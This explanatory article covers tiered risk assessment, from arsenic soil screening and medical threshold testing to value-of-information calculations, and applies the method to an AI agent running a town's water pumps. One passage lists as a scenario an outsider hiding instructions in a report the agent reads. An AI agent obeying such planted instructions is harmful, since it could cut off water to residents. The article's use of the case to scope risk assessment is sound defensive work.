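# Tiered risk assessment: from quick screening to detailed analysis of single pathways

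## What tiered risk assessment is

Tiered risk assessment is a method for studying many possible harms when there isn't enough time or money to study each one in detail. Analysts first look quickly at every harm, using assumptions that make each one seem worse than it probably is. They drop the ones that still look small. The rest go through a slower, better-informed analysis, and perhaps another after that, until the analysts know enough to decide. Each level of analysis is called a tier and has its own methods, cost and rules for what happens next. Regulators and engineers use versions of the method for pesticides, nuclear plants, dams and fisheries, and some researchers now apply it to advanced AI systems.

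Contaminated land is the easiest place to see it work, because there the first tier can come down to comparing two numbers.

### One plot of soil, three tiers

Suppose a builder wants to put houses where a workshop used to stand, and a laboratory finds arsenic in the soil. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Risk-Based Corrective Action* (2022), a voluntary standard for sites where chemicals have leaked or spilled, offers three tiers for assessing whether the arsenic is a problem. Before the first tier, the assessor draws up a model of the site that describes where the chemical is, how it could move, and who could come into contact with it now or later. If no route connects the arsenic to anybody, the work stops there.

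Otherwise, the assessor moves to tier 1 and compares the measured concentration with a screening level, a generic limit that is the same for every site with that kind of land use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes tables of these limits, which it calculates for a hypothetical resident with fairly high exposure. In EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)*, this person spends most or all of the day at home, stays for 26 years, and swallows 200 mg of soil and dust a day as a small child and 100 mg a day after that. EPA also assumes by default that the body absorbs 60% as much arsenic from soil as from water, a figure at the 95th percentile of the soils that researchers have tested. EPA then works backwards to the concentration at which this resident's lifetime risk of cancer would rise by one in a million. For arsenic in residential soil, that concentration was 0.68 milligrams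 per kilogram in November 2020, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Screening Levels*.

Tier 1 assumes that a person is exposed right where the contamination is. At tier 2, the assessor mostly keeps the same equations but replaces assumed conditions with the site's actual ones. For example, the assessor can move the point of exposure to where someone would plausibly encounter the contamination, such as a drinking-water well two hundred metres away. Tier 3 takes much more effort. The assessor models how the chemical travels through the ground at the site, uses data on how much of it a body would absorb, and runs the calculations for a range of residents instead of one highly exposed resident.

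| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Generic, from a table | Same method, with site values | Specific to the site, from detailed models |
| Where the person is | At the source | At a likely point of contact | At a likely point of contact, with detailed modelling of how the chemical gets there |
| Concentration | Often the highest found | Can be a representative average | Can vary over place and time |
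| Exposure | Single cautious values | Single values that fit the site | Often probability distributions |

The target level of protection doesn't change between tiers. In ASTM's *Standard Guide for Risk-Based Corrective Action* (2000), an earlier edition, the limits at all three tiers are meant to protect human health to a similar degree. Later tiers are less cautious because they involve less uncertainty. A tier 3 limit ten times higher than the tier 1 limit therefore means that the first calculation overstated the dose, not that anyone has accepted ten times the risk.

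Suppose the plot has 10 mg/kg of arsenic, about fifteen times the tier 1 level, and a laboratory test shows that the body would absorb 20% as much arsenic from this soil as from water. EPA's default is 60%, so the result cuts the dose from swallowed soil to a third and raises the limit to roughly 2 mg/kg, ignoring skin contact, which the test does not affect. The plot still exceeds the limit by a factor of five. The assessor then samples clean land next door and finds 9 or 10 mg/kg there as well. The workshop seems to have added very little, and EPA generally does not clean up below natural background, so the plot can probably leave the process even though it exceeds the revised limit.

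ASTM lists data from that kind of absorption test under tier 3. EPA has a validated laboratory method for the test and recommends that method whenever a site needs its own figure, so the exact line between tiers is partly convention.

When the soil meets the limit at any tier, ASTM calls for no further action. If it fails, the owner may move to a deeper tier, take an interim measure, or clean up to the current tier's limit. Digging out a small patch can cost less than studying it further. For some pathways, the assessor may skip from tier 1 to tier 3. Tier 3 is the last tier, so a site that still fails there needs cleanup, or an interim measure and a reassessment.

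In its guidance for New Zealand, Landcare Research expects tier 2 to be the most detailed analysis for most sites there, and thinks few are large or complex enough to justify tier 3. Its tier 2 is also less demanding than ASTM's. It is mainly a more thorough search of the literature to adjust the generic limits to the site, with more fieldwork only where necessary.

EPA describes the same progression as a move from screening-level to refined assessment. In EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*, the assessor asks after each round whether the assessment is good enough for its purpose, and does another round if it isn't. But EPA acknowledges that many assessments end because the data, time or money runs out.

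### The vocabulary

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk for engineers in 1981 with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, a specific account of how harm could come about, from first event to final damage. The risk is the whole list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence, written as a set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*). In the arsenic case, one triplet would be that a child grows up on the plot and swallows its soil for years (*s*), the extra chance of illness is one in a million (*p*), and the illness is cancer (*x*).

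People often reduce the list to one number by multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding the products. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an introduction to the subject, the Stanford risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) calls this simple but insufficient, because the average hides the extremes. One certain death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths give the same product, but many decision makers would treat them differently. She also says that anyone who ignores a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly. This is a fairly heavy demand on the first tier of any assessment, which leaves out many things at once.

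A pathway is the chain of causes that links a source of danger to a harm. For example, arsenic in soil can get into house dust, then onto a person's hand and into their mouth. A scenario is a specific case of a pathway, such as a particular family living in a particular house for 26 years. ASTM divides a pathway into a source, a point where a person contacts the chemical, a route into the body, and the person. If the person is away from the source, the pathway also includes the air or water that carries the chemical to them. If any of these links is missing, the pathway is incomplete and the assessor can stop analysing it.

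Screening is the quick assessment that sorts scenarios into those the analyst dismisses and those that need more work. It relies on conservative assumptions, which deliberately overstate the risk, such as assuming that a resident never goes out. The screening level is the value below which the analyst dismisses a scenario at that tier. A trigger is any result or event, agreed beforehand, that sends a scenario to a deeper tier or reopens a dismissed one. The simplest example is a contaminant concentration in soil above the screening level.

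Screening can wrongly dismiss a serious risk or send a small one on for deeper analysis that it didn't need. The first error can hurt people and the second mostly wastes money, so it makes sense to tolerate more of the second. EPA's *Measuring Contaminant Concentrations in Soil*, part of its 1996 screening guidance, sets limits for both. It presumes that a plot needs investigation unless sampling shows otherwise. If the true average concentration is at least twice the screening level, the chance of wrongly dismissing the plot should be at most 5%. If the true average is half the screening level or less, the chance of an unnecessary investigation may be as high as 20%.

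Between those two points EPA mostly gives up on precision, because telling a plot just above the level from one just below it would take more samples than project managers will pay for. Some plots between one and two times the level will therefore pass. EPA accepts this because the level is already cautious. That seems reasonable, but it means that the safety margin in the screening level is partly used up by the errors that come with limited sampling. An assessor who later relies on the same margin to excuse something else is counting it twice.

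### Why a fail proves so little

A cautious first tier can support the conclusion that a risk is small, but not that it is large, because it is designed to overestimate risk. A high estimate may result from the cautious assumptions rather than from a large risk.

Let *R* be the true risk, *U* the tier 1 estimate and *L* the screening level. If the assumptions together overstate the danger, then *R* is no greater than *U*. If *U* is below *L*, the estimate passes the screen, and *R* must be below *L* too. If *U* is above *L*, the estimate fails, but *R* could still be on either side of *L*, because the assessor knows only that it lies between zero and *U*.

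Arsenic can fail tier 1 even at concentrations typical of ordinary soil. The median concentration in US topsoil is 5.2 mg/kg, according to a federal survey of 4,857 sites cited in guidance from ITRC, a coalition of state environmental regulators. EPA estimates risk by multiplying the concentration by the target risk and dividing by the screening level. With a target risk of one in a million and a screening level of 0.68 mg/kg, the estimate for median US soil is 5.2 × 0.000001 / 0.68, or about 7.6 in a million. That soil exceeds the screening level by a factor of more than seven, but its estimated risk is within the range EPA uses for managing cancer risk, one in a million to one in ten thousand. In *Natural arsenic levels in Ohio soils exceed regulatory standards*, Pratt (2014) reported that all 842 soil samples exceeded EPA's recommended level, which was then 0.39 mg/kg. Even the lowest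 Ohio reading, about 2 mg/kg, would exceed 0.68 mg/kg.

According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), exceeding a screening level suggests the need for further evaluation but does not by itself call for a clean-up. ASTM likewise warns users against prescribing tier 1 levels as clean-up standards for all sites.

The Ohio result also points to a problem with the screening level, since a level that every sample exceeds can't show which samples need closer study. A similar problem arose with lead. In 2024 EPA recommended a screening level of 100 parts per million (ppm) for residential soil where children were also exposed to lead from other sources, and 200 ppm elsewhere. EPA's *Residential Lead Directive for CERCLA Sites and RCRA Hazardous Waste Cleanup Program* (Busterud, 2025) replaced that guidance and returned to a single level of 200 ppm, partly because the lower level fell below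 background in many areas. The directive also set a level of 600 ppm to identify properties that should have priority for soil removal. Neither number is a default clean-up level.

The US healthy-housing group NCHH (2026) objects that children living on soil with 200 to 600 ppm of lead will now lose the interim protection they used to have during the investigation. This is a good objection, and it applies to other contaminants too. A fail at tier 1 proves little, but a more conclusive detailed study can take a long time, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime for the people living on the soil.

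A pass can also mislead, because *R* ≤ *U* holds only for the pathways and conditions that the screening level covers. EPA's tables leave out some pathways, including eating local fish and breathing vapour that seeps into a house from below. Each level also covers only one chemical, so a plot could pass for each of ten chemicals and still have a worrying total risk. For chemicals that damage the body in the same way, EPA's remedy is to screen against a tenth of the usual hazard. When a pathway has no limit, ASTM sends it on to tier 2 rather than counting it as a pass.

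### Tiers of analysis and classes of risk

A tier describes how thoroughly a risk has been assessed, which often doesn't match how serious the risk is. Assessors take a site to tier 3 when the cheaper tiers haven't settled the question, so the site may still turn out to be harmless. A site with an obvious and severe problem may never reach tier 2, because the owner cleans it up straight away.

Classes of risk, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, differ from tiers of assessment, though people often call them risk tiers. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sifting job applications, requires disclosure in cases like chatbots, and leaves most other systems largely alone. A system's category depends mainly on what the system is for, and determines which legal duties apply. A system does not start in the lowest category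 and move up as analysts learn more about it, so an assessor could study a high-risk system superficially or a minimal-risk one in depth without changing its category.

Even within its own field, "tier" is used inconsistently, sometimes for a level of analysis and sometimes for a class of risk. EPA's guide to screening levels uses it in the second sense when it sorts PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, into "tiers" of high, low and lowest risk and persistence. The lead order contains a threshold of each kind. The first, 200 ppm, determines whether a property is investigated further, and the second, 600 ppm, identifies the properties that may pose the greatest threat. From here on, "tier" always means a level of analysis.

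### Why the method appeals for AI

Screening is most useful when the list is long and each item takes a lot of work to study. Canada had to consider 23,000 substances under its 1999 environmental protection law. It assessed each one quickly, then looked more closely at those that might matter, and EPA cites the programme as a model case. Advanced AI presents a similar list of risks, though not yet as long. The same general-purpose model might help with fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons, or might do damage through its own mistakes while acting for a user, and each of these risks includes many scenarios. A careful study of a single pathway can take months, and by then the developer may have released another model.

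AI risk assessment has no such table. EPA's limit for arsenic rests on toxicology and on measurements of how much soil children swallow, so an assessor knows roughly which way the limit errs and why. Nobody has a comparable limit for a model that helps people write malware, so a first tier for AI needs another basis for caution.

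## Choosing the tiers and the rules for moving between them

Before any screening starts, somebody has to decide how many tiers there will be, what question each one answers, how much it may cost, and which results move a scenario to the next tier. These choices depend on the decision the assessment is meant to inform.

### Start from the decision

Suppose a company must decide by March whether to release a product. An analysis that arrives in June is too late to help. Estimating a risk to three decimal places doesn't help either if the company would make the same decision at any plausible value.

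EPA's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), which covers hazardous waste sites, describes three tiers. At tier 1 the assessor makes a single estimate of risk from fixed inputs. Tier 2 is a Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs picked at random from their likely ranges. This gives a spread of risks instead of one number. Tier 3 uses more advanced models that separate real differences between people from lack of knowledge. EPA advises moving to a higher tier only if the result could affect the site manager's decision. It also warns that a complex analysis can give a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse.

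High uncertainty alone does not justify sending a scenario to the deepest tier. *Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing* (2020) explains that a very uncertain factor may contribute little to the risk, and that even a finding that changes the risk estimate a lot has no value if the decision stays the same. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with chemicals. If the whole plausible range of a chemical's risk lies below the legal limit, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. The same is true if a chemical is so toxic that even the most favourable estimate calls for the strictest controls. More study helps when the range includes a point where the decision changes.

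The questions should get narrower from tier to tier. CoastAdapt's *Basics of the three levels of risk assessment* (2026), a guide to coastal climate risks, uses a beach road as an example. A council first learns from published summaries and staff workshops that coastal flooding may become a problem. It then learns from local studies and outside stakeholders that this road has a high risk of flooding in storms. At the third level, consultants with detailed models can tell it that the road will flood more often than its materials can stand, and that erosion may undermine the foundations. CoastAdapt rates the cost of the three levels as minimal, moderate and high, and advises against basing final decisions about major infrastructure on the first two. The third level makes the estimates more precise but not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows exactly how far the sea will rise.

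An extra tier is worth having if it lets analysts answer a question they couldn't answer with the previous tier, and takes much less work than the next one. Each tier also needs a limit on the hours spent per scenario. Without one, analysts tend to spend most of their time on whichever scenarios they opened first.

### Three exits

Every tier needs an option to act now, as well as options to dismiss a scenario or study it in more depth. Without it, analysts would keep studying an obviously serious scenario while the harm continued. The Canadian programme for 23,000 substances had all three options. As EPA describes it, a screening assessment could lead to no further action, a fuller assessment, or adding the substance to a list of toxic substances that the government should consider controlling.

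Medicine has a method for deciding whether to act, stop or gather more information. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. Their formulas allow for tests that are unreliable or risky, but a simpler case is enough to show the reasoning.

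Suppose a danger would cause $1 million of damage if it is real. A safeguard that prevents all of the damage costs $100,000, and a perfectly reliable study costs $20,000. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. The three exits then have these average costs:

- Dismiss: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Act now: $100,000.
- Look deeper: $20,000 + *p* × $100,000, since the company buys the safeguard only if the study confirms the danger.

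Studying is cheaper than dismissing when *p* is above 20,000 / 900,000, or about 2.2%, and cheaper than acting when *p* is below 1 − 20,000 / 100,000, or 80%. Studying is therefore the cheapest of the three options over a very wide range of *p*.

But the calculation assumes the study takes no time. Suppose that, if the danger is real, it does $100,000 of damage before the study is finished. Studying then costs $20,000 + *p* × $200,000 on average. The lower threshold rises only from 2.2% to 2.5%, while the upper one drops from 80% to 40%. Delay therefore mainly strengthens the case for acting at once, and only slightly strengthens the case for dismissing the danger.

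Acting at once is also better when the safeguard costs no more than the study, as when an owner can dig out a small patch of contaminated soil. But the comparison must also count whatever people lose because of the safeguard, and some safeguards are hard to undo. Policymakers face this problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, calls it an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

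Where the thresholds are set determines how many cases go on to the next tier. Many hospitals sort patients with chest pain by measuring a protein from damaged heart muscle, once on arrival and again an hour later. In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, this method ruled out a heart attack in 2,306 patients, ruled one in for 1,146, and left 961 in a middle group for observation. After further tests, doctors diagnosed a heart attack in 7.2% of the middle group. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* compares two sets of thresholds on the same patients. The older set left 63% of them in the middle group and the newer set 50%, but the newer set wrongly ruled in about 6% of the patients without a heart attack, compared with 2% for the older set. With the same test, a designer can usually shrink the middle group only by accepting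 more mistakes in ruling patients in or out.

Assessors should write down the triggers before the results come in, because someone who has already seen an awkward number can usually find a reason to discount it. Some triggers should not depend on the score. A missing input is a good reason to look deeper, and ASTM sends a pathway without a limit to tier 2. A severe enough worst case can be another. For dismissed scenarios, the triggers are mostly events, such as somebody using the product in a new way, a safeguard failing, or a similar product causing an accident elsewhere. AI developers also use triggers, often tied to what a new model can do.

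### Fixed depth or depth that follows the results

An assessor can decide at the start how deeply to study each scenario, or let each result determine the next step. Prenatal screening for Down syndrome is a good comparison because doctors have tried both approaches and can check the outcomes.

Cuckle, Malone and colleagues (2008), in *Contingent screening for Down syndrome*, applied several screening policies to the records of 86 affected and 32,269 unaffected pregnancies from one large trial. Under a fixed policy, every woman has tests in both the first and second trimesters and gets a single result at the end. Only women with a borderline first-trimester result have the second-trimester tests under a contingent policy.

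| | Fixed | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Women who need the second round | All | 23% |
| Affected pregnancies found | 88% | 91% |
| False positives | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The difference in detection is two or three pregnancies out of 86, so the policies look about equally accurate. But the contingent policy needed less than a quarter as much second-round testing. It also found 60% of the affected pregnancies in the first round, when the fixed policy would not yet have produced any results.

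These results were calculated from old records, but *Sequential combined test, second trimester maternal serum markers, and circulating fetal cells* (Guanciali Franchi, Palka and colleagues, 2017) followed 24,408 pregnancies through a contingent programme in Italy, using cut-offs the team had worked out on earlier patients. Doctors offered a diagnostic procedure at once if the estimated chance of an affected pregnancy was 1 in 30 or higher, and no further tests if it was 1 in 900 or lower. The 11.9% of women in between were due a second blood test. The programme found 60 of 62 affected pregnancies. The other two were missed at the first tier, where the women received low-risk results. The second tier found all 28 affected pregnancies that reached it.

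However, letting earlier results decide how deeply to study each scenario is only as reliable as the first screen. If the quick score poorly predicts what a full study would find, the assessor is dismissing scenarios more or less at random, and it would be better to pick a few by severity and study them all fully. Fixing the depth in advance also makes budgeting easier and keeps the assessor from stopping as soon as the answer is convenient. PRA for AI, a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems, has preset levels that range from a quick scan to a full technical analysis.

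A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to full analysis of the few scenarios with the gravest consequences, and to use earlier results to decide how deeply to analyze the rest. The depth of analysis can also vary within a scenario. EPA recommends checking at every tier which inputs affect the result most, and lets assessors keep simple fixed values for the others even in an advanced analysis.

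### What a more cautious screen costs

Suppose 10 of 200 scenarios are serious, but nobody knows which. Screening takes 2 hours per scenario and detailed analysis takes 200 hours. For simplicity, assume that the detailed analysis is always right.

A cautious screen sends 95% of the serious scenarios to detailed analysis and clears 70% of the harmless ones. Screening the list takes 400 hours. On average, 9.5 serious scenarios and 57 harmless ones go on to detailed analysis, which takes another 13,300 hours. A laxer screen sends on 80% of the serious scenarios and clears 90% of the harmless ones, so an average of 8 serious and 19 harmless scenarios go on.

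| | Scenarios analysed in detail | Total hours | Serious scenarios missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer screen | 27 | 5,800 | 2 |
| Cautious screen | 66.5 | 13,700 | 0.5 |
| No screen, analyse everything | 200 | 40,000 | 0 |

The cautious screen takes 7,900 more hours than the laxer one and avoids 1.5 misses, or about 5,300 hours per avoided miss. Analysts spend 7,600 of those extra hours on 38 harmless scenarios and 300 on the additional serious ones.

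The hours needed to avoid each further miss rise steeply from there. The laxer screen avoids 8 misses for 5,800 hours compared with doing nothing, or 725 hours each. To avoid the last half a miss, the assessor has to drop the screen and analyse everything, which takes another 26,300 hours. That is 52,600 hours per avoided miss, ten times as many as in the step before.

So the choice depends on how much damage a missed scenario would do. If an hour of analysis costs $100, the cautious screen is worth it when that damage is more than about $530,000, and analysing everything is worth it above $5.3 million. Many of the harms people worry about are far larger, so on cost alone, perhaps screening is never justified for them. But analysing everything takes 40,000 hours, or about 22 years of work for one person, and there may not be enough qualified people to do it before the decision is due. The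 cautious screen takes one person between seven and eight years, and the laxer one a little over three.

The rates are invented but plausible. *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay* reports that a blood test meant to rule out heart attacks detected 97.7% of them and cleared about 61% of the other patients. Risk assessors seldom have figures like these, and checking a screen takes a lot of work. The cautious screen dismisses about 133 scenarios, of which an average of 0.5 are serious. Analysing ten of the dismissed scenarios at random would take 2,000 hours and have roughly a 4% chance of finding a miss. Error rates are easier to learn in fields such as pesticides and fisheries, where people have compared quick screens with fuller studies.

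A middle tier could reduce the hours needed. Suppose that after the cautious screen, the assessor spends 20 hours on each remaining scenario, sends 90% of the serious ones on to detailed analysis, and clears 70% of the others. About 26 scenarios then need detailed analysis, and the total falls from 13,700 hours to about 6,900.

But misses accumulate across tiers. If the two tiers' errors are independent, the share of serious scenarios that passes both is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the assessor misses 1.45 of the 10 instead of 0.5. The share could be as high as 0.90 if the middle tier tends to miss the same scenarios that the first has already dropped, or as low as 0.85 if the two never miss the same one. The loss also grows with the number of tiers, and five that each pass 95% would together pass only 77%. A deeper tier can't make up for an earlier dismissal because the scenario never reaches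 it, as happened with both of the pregnancies missed in Italy.

The middle tier saves about 7,200 hours for each additional miss, so it is a good choice if avoiding a miss is worth less than that. It also compares well with the laxer screen alone, avoiding about half a miss for roughly 1,100 extra hours.

### When more study stops paying

The value of information is the improvement that an assessor can expect in a decision from learning something before making it. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expected values*, give the standard formula for perfect information, which removes all uncertainty. Let *V*(*a*, *s*) be the value of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *s*. Then

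value of perfect information = E[max *V*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*V*(*a*, *s*)]

where E is the average over all possible states and max picks the best action. In the first term, the decision maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, the decision maker has to pick one action for all states. The difference is an upper limit on what any real study can be worth. Akinlotan and colleagues point out that this makes it useful even when the available study is nowhere near perfect: if the limit is low enough, the decision maker should skip the study and choose.

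Take the earlier example again, with $1 million of possible damage, a $100,000 safeguard and no harm from delay.

| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice without a study | Average cost of that choice | Average cost with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Dismiss | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| 5% | Dismiss | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 10% | Either | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
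| 50% | Safeguard | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 95% | Safeguard | $100,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 |

If the study costs $20,000, the assessor should dismiss the risk without it when the probability is 0.5%, and act without it when the probability is 95%. Information is worth most at 10%, where dismissing and acting are equally good choices.

Real studies sometimes give wrong results. Suppose the chance of a real danger is 5%, and the study detects 90% of real dangers but raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. It will give a positive result 14% of the time, and the company will then buy the safeguard, which contributes $14,000 to the expected cost. It will miss a real danger 0.5% of the time, which contributes another $5,000. The total is $19,000, against $50,000 without the study, so the study is worth $31,000. At a price of $20,000, the company should commission it. At $40,000 it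 shouldn't, even though that is below the $45,000 limit for perfect information.

A study can be valuable on average and still have a high chance of changing nothing. Akinlotan and colleagues look at a disease test for a site where conservationists might release frogs. On average, the test improves the outcome by about 10 frogs, but there is a 40% chance that its result won't change the plan, in which case it has no value. They suggest that this might deter a cautious decision maker. Rejecting a study because it might not change the plan may be reasonable for a conservation team with little money, but it would be a poor rule for safety work. The study in the example above changes nothing 86% of the time and is still worth its cost.

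Time can matter even more than accuracy. EPA has developed a five-day animal test of how a chemical affects gene activity, as a substitute for two-year studies in rodents. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, an assessment based on the quick test takes less than a year once the chemical is in the laboratory, while the traditional process can take several years. Paoli (2023), in *Value of Information Case Study*, reports a comparison of the two under 153 combinations of assumptions about exposure, health effects and costs. The quick test was the better choice in all 153 for a regulator who weighs health against the cost of controls, and in 127 (83%) for one who acts whenever the risk exceeds a fixed target.

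Paoli also found that, for the regulator who weighs costs, the slow test had a negative net benefit in 48% of the combinations and the quick test in 19%, meaning that no test would have been better. These results call for some caution because EPA was evaluating its own product. The chemicals also had no toxicity data to begin with, which makes it easier for a rough answer to be more useful than a late one.

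Calculations by Price and colleagues show that faster tests have an advantage because regulators can use their results for more years. They divide a test's cost by the number of years in which regulators can use its results to make correct decisions, giving later years less weight. Over a twenty-year period, a $5 million test that takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90% of the time costs about $0.85 million per year of correct decisions. A two-year test with the same price and accuracy costs about $0.42 million per year of correct decisions. Making the ten-year test perfectly accurate only lowers its figure to $0.76 million.

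Price and colleagues find that uncertainty becomes about as important as cost and time when regulators must choose among several levels of control and small differences in risk matter. Their measure treats all wrong decisions alike, so banning a harmless chemical counts the same as approving a deadly one. This is a serious limitation for a screen whose main purpose is to avoid wrongly dismissing risks.

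### Guesses and catastrophes

All of these calculations need a probability and a loss. For the worst scenarios, the probability may be a guess, and people may not agree even roughly on the loss. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. An infinite loss makes the rule useless, because any danger with a probability above zero then justifies any safeguard with a finite price, and nobody can afford them all.

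A large finite loss can also keep a study from changing a decision. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, a safeguard would cost $20 million, and an available study detects 95% of real dangers and clears 90% of harmless cases. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 million, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. A positive result would raise the expected loss to about $9.5 million, still too little to justify the safeguard. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. A negative result would reduce the expected loss to about $56 million, still more than the safeguard costs.

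The study is therefore worthless in both cases, for opposite reasons. Whether to buy the safeguard depends on how bad people think the catastrophe would be, which the study doesn't measure. The case with the larger loss also shows the danger of relying on the limit for perfect information. That limit is nearly $20 million, because perfect knowledge would almost always let the decision maker save the price of the safeguard, but a study with a seemingly good 5% miss rate is worth nothing.

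The assessor may be able to get more out of the same study by changing its cut-off. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, criticises the threshold method for treating tests as giving only a yes or a no, with fixed error rates. Many tests give a score, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this makes doctors test too little. In the $10 trillion case, suppose a stricter cut-off clears only 40% of harmless cases but misses one real danger in a thousand. A negative result would bring the expected loss down to about $2.5 million, well below the price of the safeguard, and the study would be worth about $7 million. However, somebody has to show that the miss rate is one in a thousand, which is very hard for an event that has never happened.

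Barrett compares options by how much risk they remove per dollar, which avoids putting a dollar value on catastrophe. Research is then worth funding as long as it improves that ratio after its own cost is included. This seems better than arguing over how much civilisation is worth. The method only ranks options, though, so someone still has to set the total budget. It also needs probabilities, and Barrett acknowledges that a lack of data on rare or unprecedented events often leads to large uncertainties and biases.

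Studying catastrophes one at a time has another problem, which an American Economic Association summary of work by Martin and Pindyck (2015) illustrates with asteroid defence. If society first removes the threat of catastrophic climate change, it becomes somewhat less willing to pay to deflect asteroids, though they are just as dangerous as before. Dealing with one scenario can therefore change the value of studying another, so a ranking made at the start may need revising.

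An assessor who has only guesses for the inputs can still run the calculation at both ends of the plausible range. If both results lead to the same decision about the scenario, the guess doesn't matter. If they lead to different decisions, the scenario should go to a deeper tier, provided that tier could realistically narrow the range. If it couldn't, more analysis would mainly delay the decision, and a cheap safeguard that is easy to reverse is usually the best choice. If there is no such safeguard, whoever is responsible has to decide how large a chance of catastrophe to accept, and should put that number in writing.

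## The first tier: listing scenarios and screening them

Once the triggers and budgets are in place, the assessor can begin tier 1 by fixing the scope and time frame. The next steps are to list scenarios, group similar ones, choose a worst plausible case for each group, estimate its risk cautiously, and compare the estimate with the screening level. Each step must be quick because the list may have hundreds of entries.

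Suppose a water utility lets an AI agent adjust the pumps that supply a town. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. This one changes a pump setting 10,000 times a year, and the utility wants to know whether the agent could leave people without water.

### Scope and time frame

A general-purpose AI model has so many uses that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes the model's risk intractable to assess. She borrows a remedy from self-driving cars, whose engineers write down the specific conditions in which the car should behave properly, called its operational design domain. For the pump agent, the domain might be the town's twelve pumps, ordinary demand and working pressure sensors.

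The assessor then has to ask what happens outside those conditions. An engineer might give the agent a job nobody planned for, or an outsider might hide instructions in a report the agent reads. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says the scope should include unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but finds that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

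A danger can also be negligible in one state of the system and serious in another. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, set out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant owners to screen. (PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments, models that estimate how often a reactor core would suffer damage.) They tell analysts to apply the screening criteria separately to each mode of operation, such as full power and shutdown. For the pumps, this would mean screening separately for a drought, a large fire and a week when two pumps are out for repair.

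The time frame covers both the period of operation, usually a year, and how long the assessor follows each scenario after its first event. If the agent sets a pump too low at midnight, the tank may not run dry until the next afternoon, so an assessor who stops after an hour will see no harm. Nuclear analysts often follow an accident for 24 hours. Drouin and colleagues let them dismiss a scenario that causes no core damage in that time only if it would cause none later, even without emergency measures started after the 24 hours.

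An AI system's period of operation can be shorter than it appears, because the supplier may replace the model. If that happens in March, an estimate for the calendar year is valid only until then.

### Listing scenarios

Starting from an existing list helps, because people who start from scratch tend to write down whatever they already worry about. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) includes a list of hazards for reactor analysts to consider. Several such lists exist for AI, including the hazard taxonomy in PRA for AI.

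Somebody who knows the system still has to turn a list of harms into scenarios by going through the entries and writing out what would happen. Khlaaf objects that collections of AI harms don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system or how likely it is. For the pump agent, "cyberattack" could lead to half a dozen scenarios, while "biased hiring" would lead to none.

Engineers have several methods for this, which Ziosi and colleagues review. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group takes each thing the system controls and applies guidewords to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) works similarly but adds "what if" questions and prompts about matters like timing. For pump settings, the two might produce these scenarios:

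| Prompt | Scenario |
|---|---|
| No | Demand rises and the agent doesn't start a pump |
| More | The agent sets the pressure too high and a main bursts |
| Less | The agent sets the pressure too low and houses on the hill lose water |
| Timing | The agent makes the right change an hour late |
| What if it picks the wrong pump? | One district gets a setting meant for another |

Working backwards from the harm also helps. A group that starts from "the town has no water" and asks what could have caused it may think of an operator who switches the agent off during an alarm and forgets to take over. The prompts above wouldn't easily produce that scenario, because the agent does nothing wrong in it.

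In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the assessor goes through a system part by part and considers how each could fail. Khlaaf thinks it suits AI badly. It comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers know roughly how often, whereas software fails systematically. If the agent misjudges demand on public holidays, it will probably do so every holiday and at every pump. FMEA also focuses on defects in components, so it can miss harm that arises from how the whole system behaves. These are strong objections to using FMEA to calculate probabilities, but going through the parts can still suggest scenarios, as long as the assessor also looks for them in other ways.

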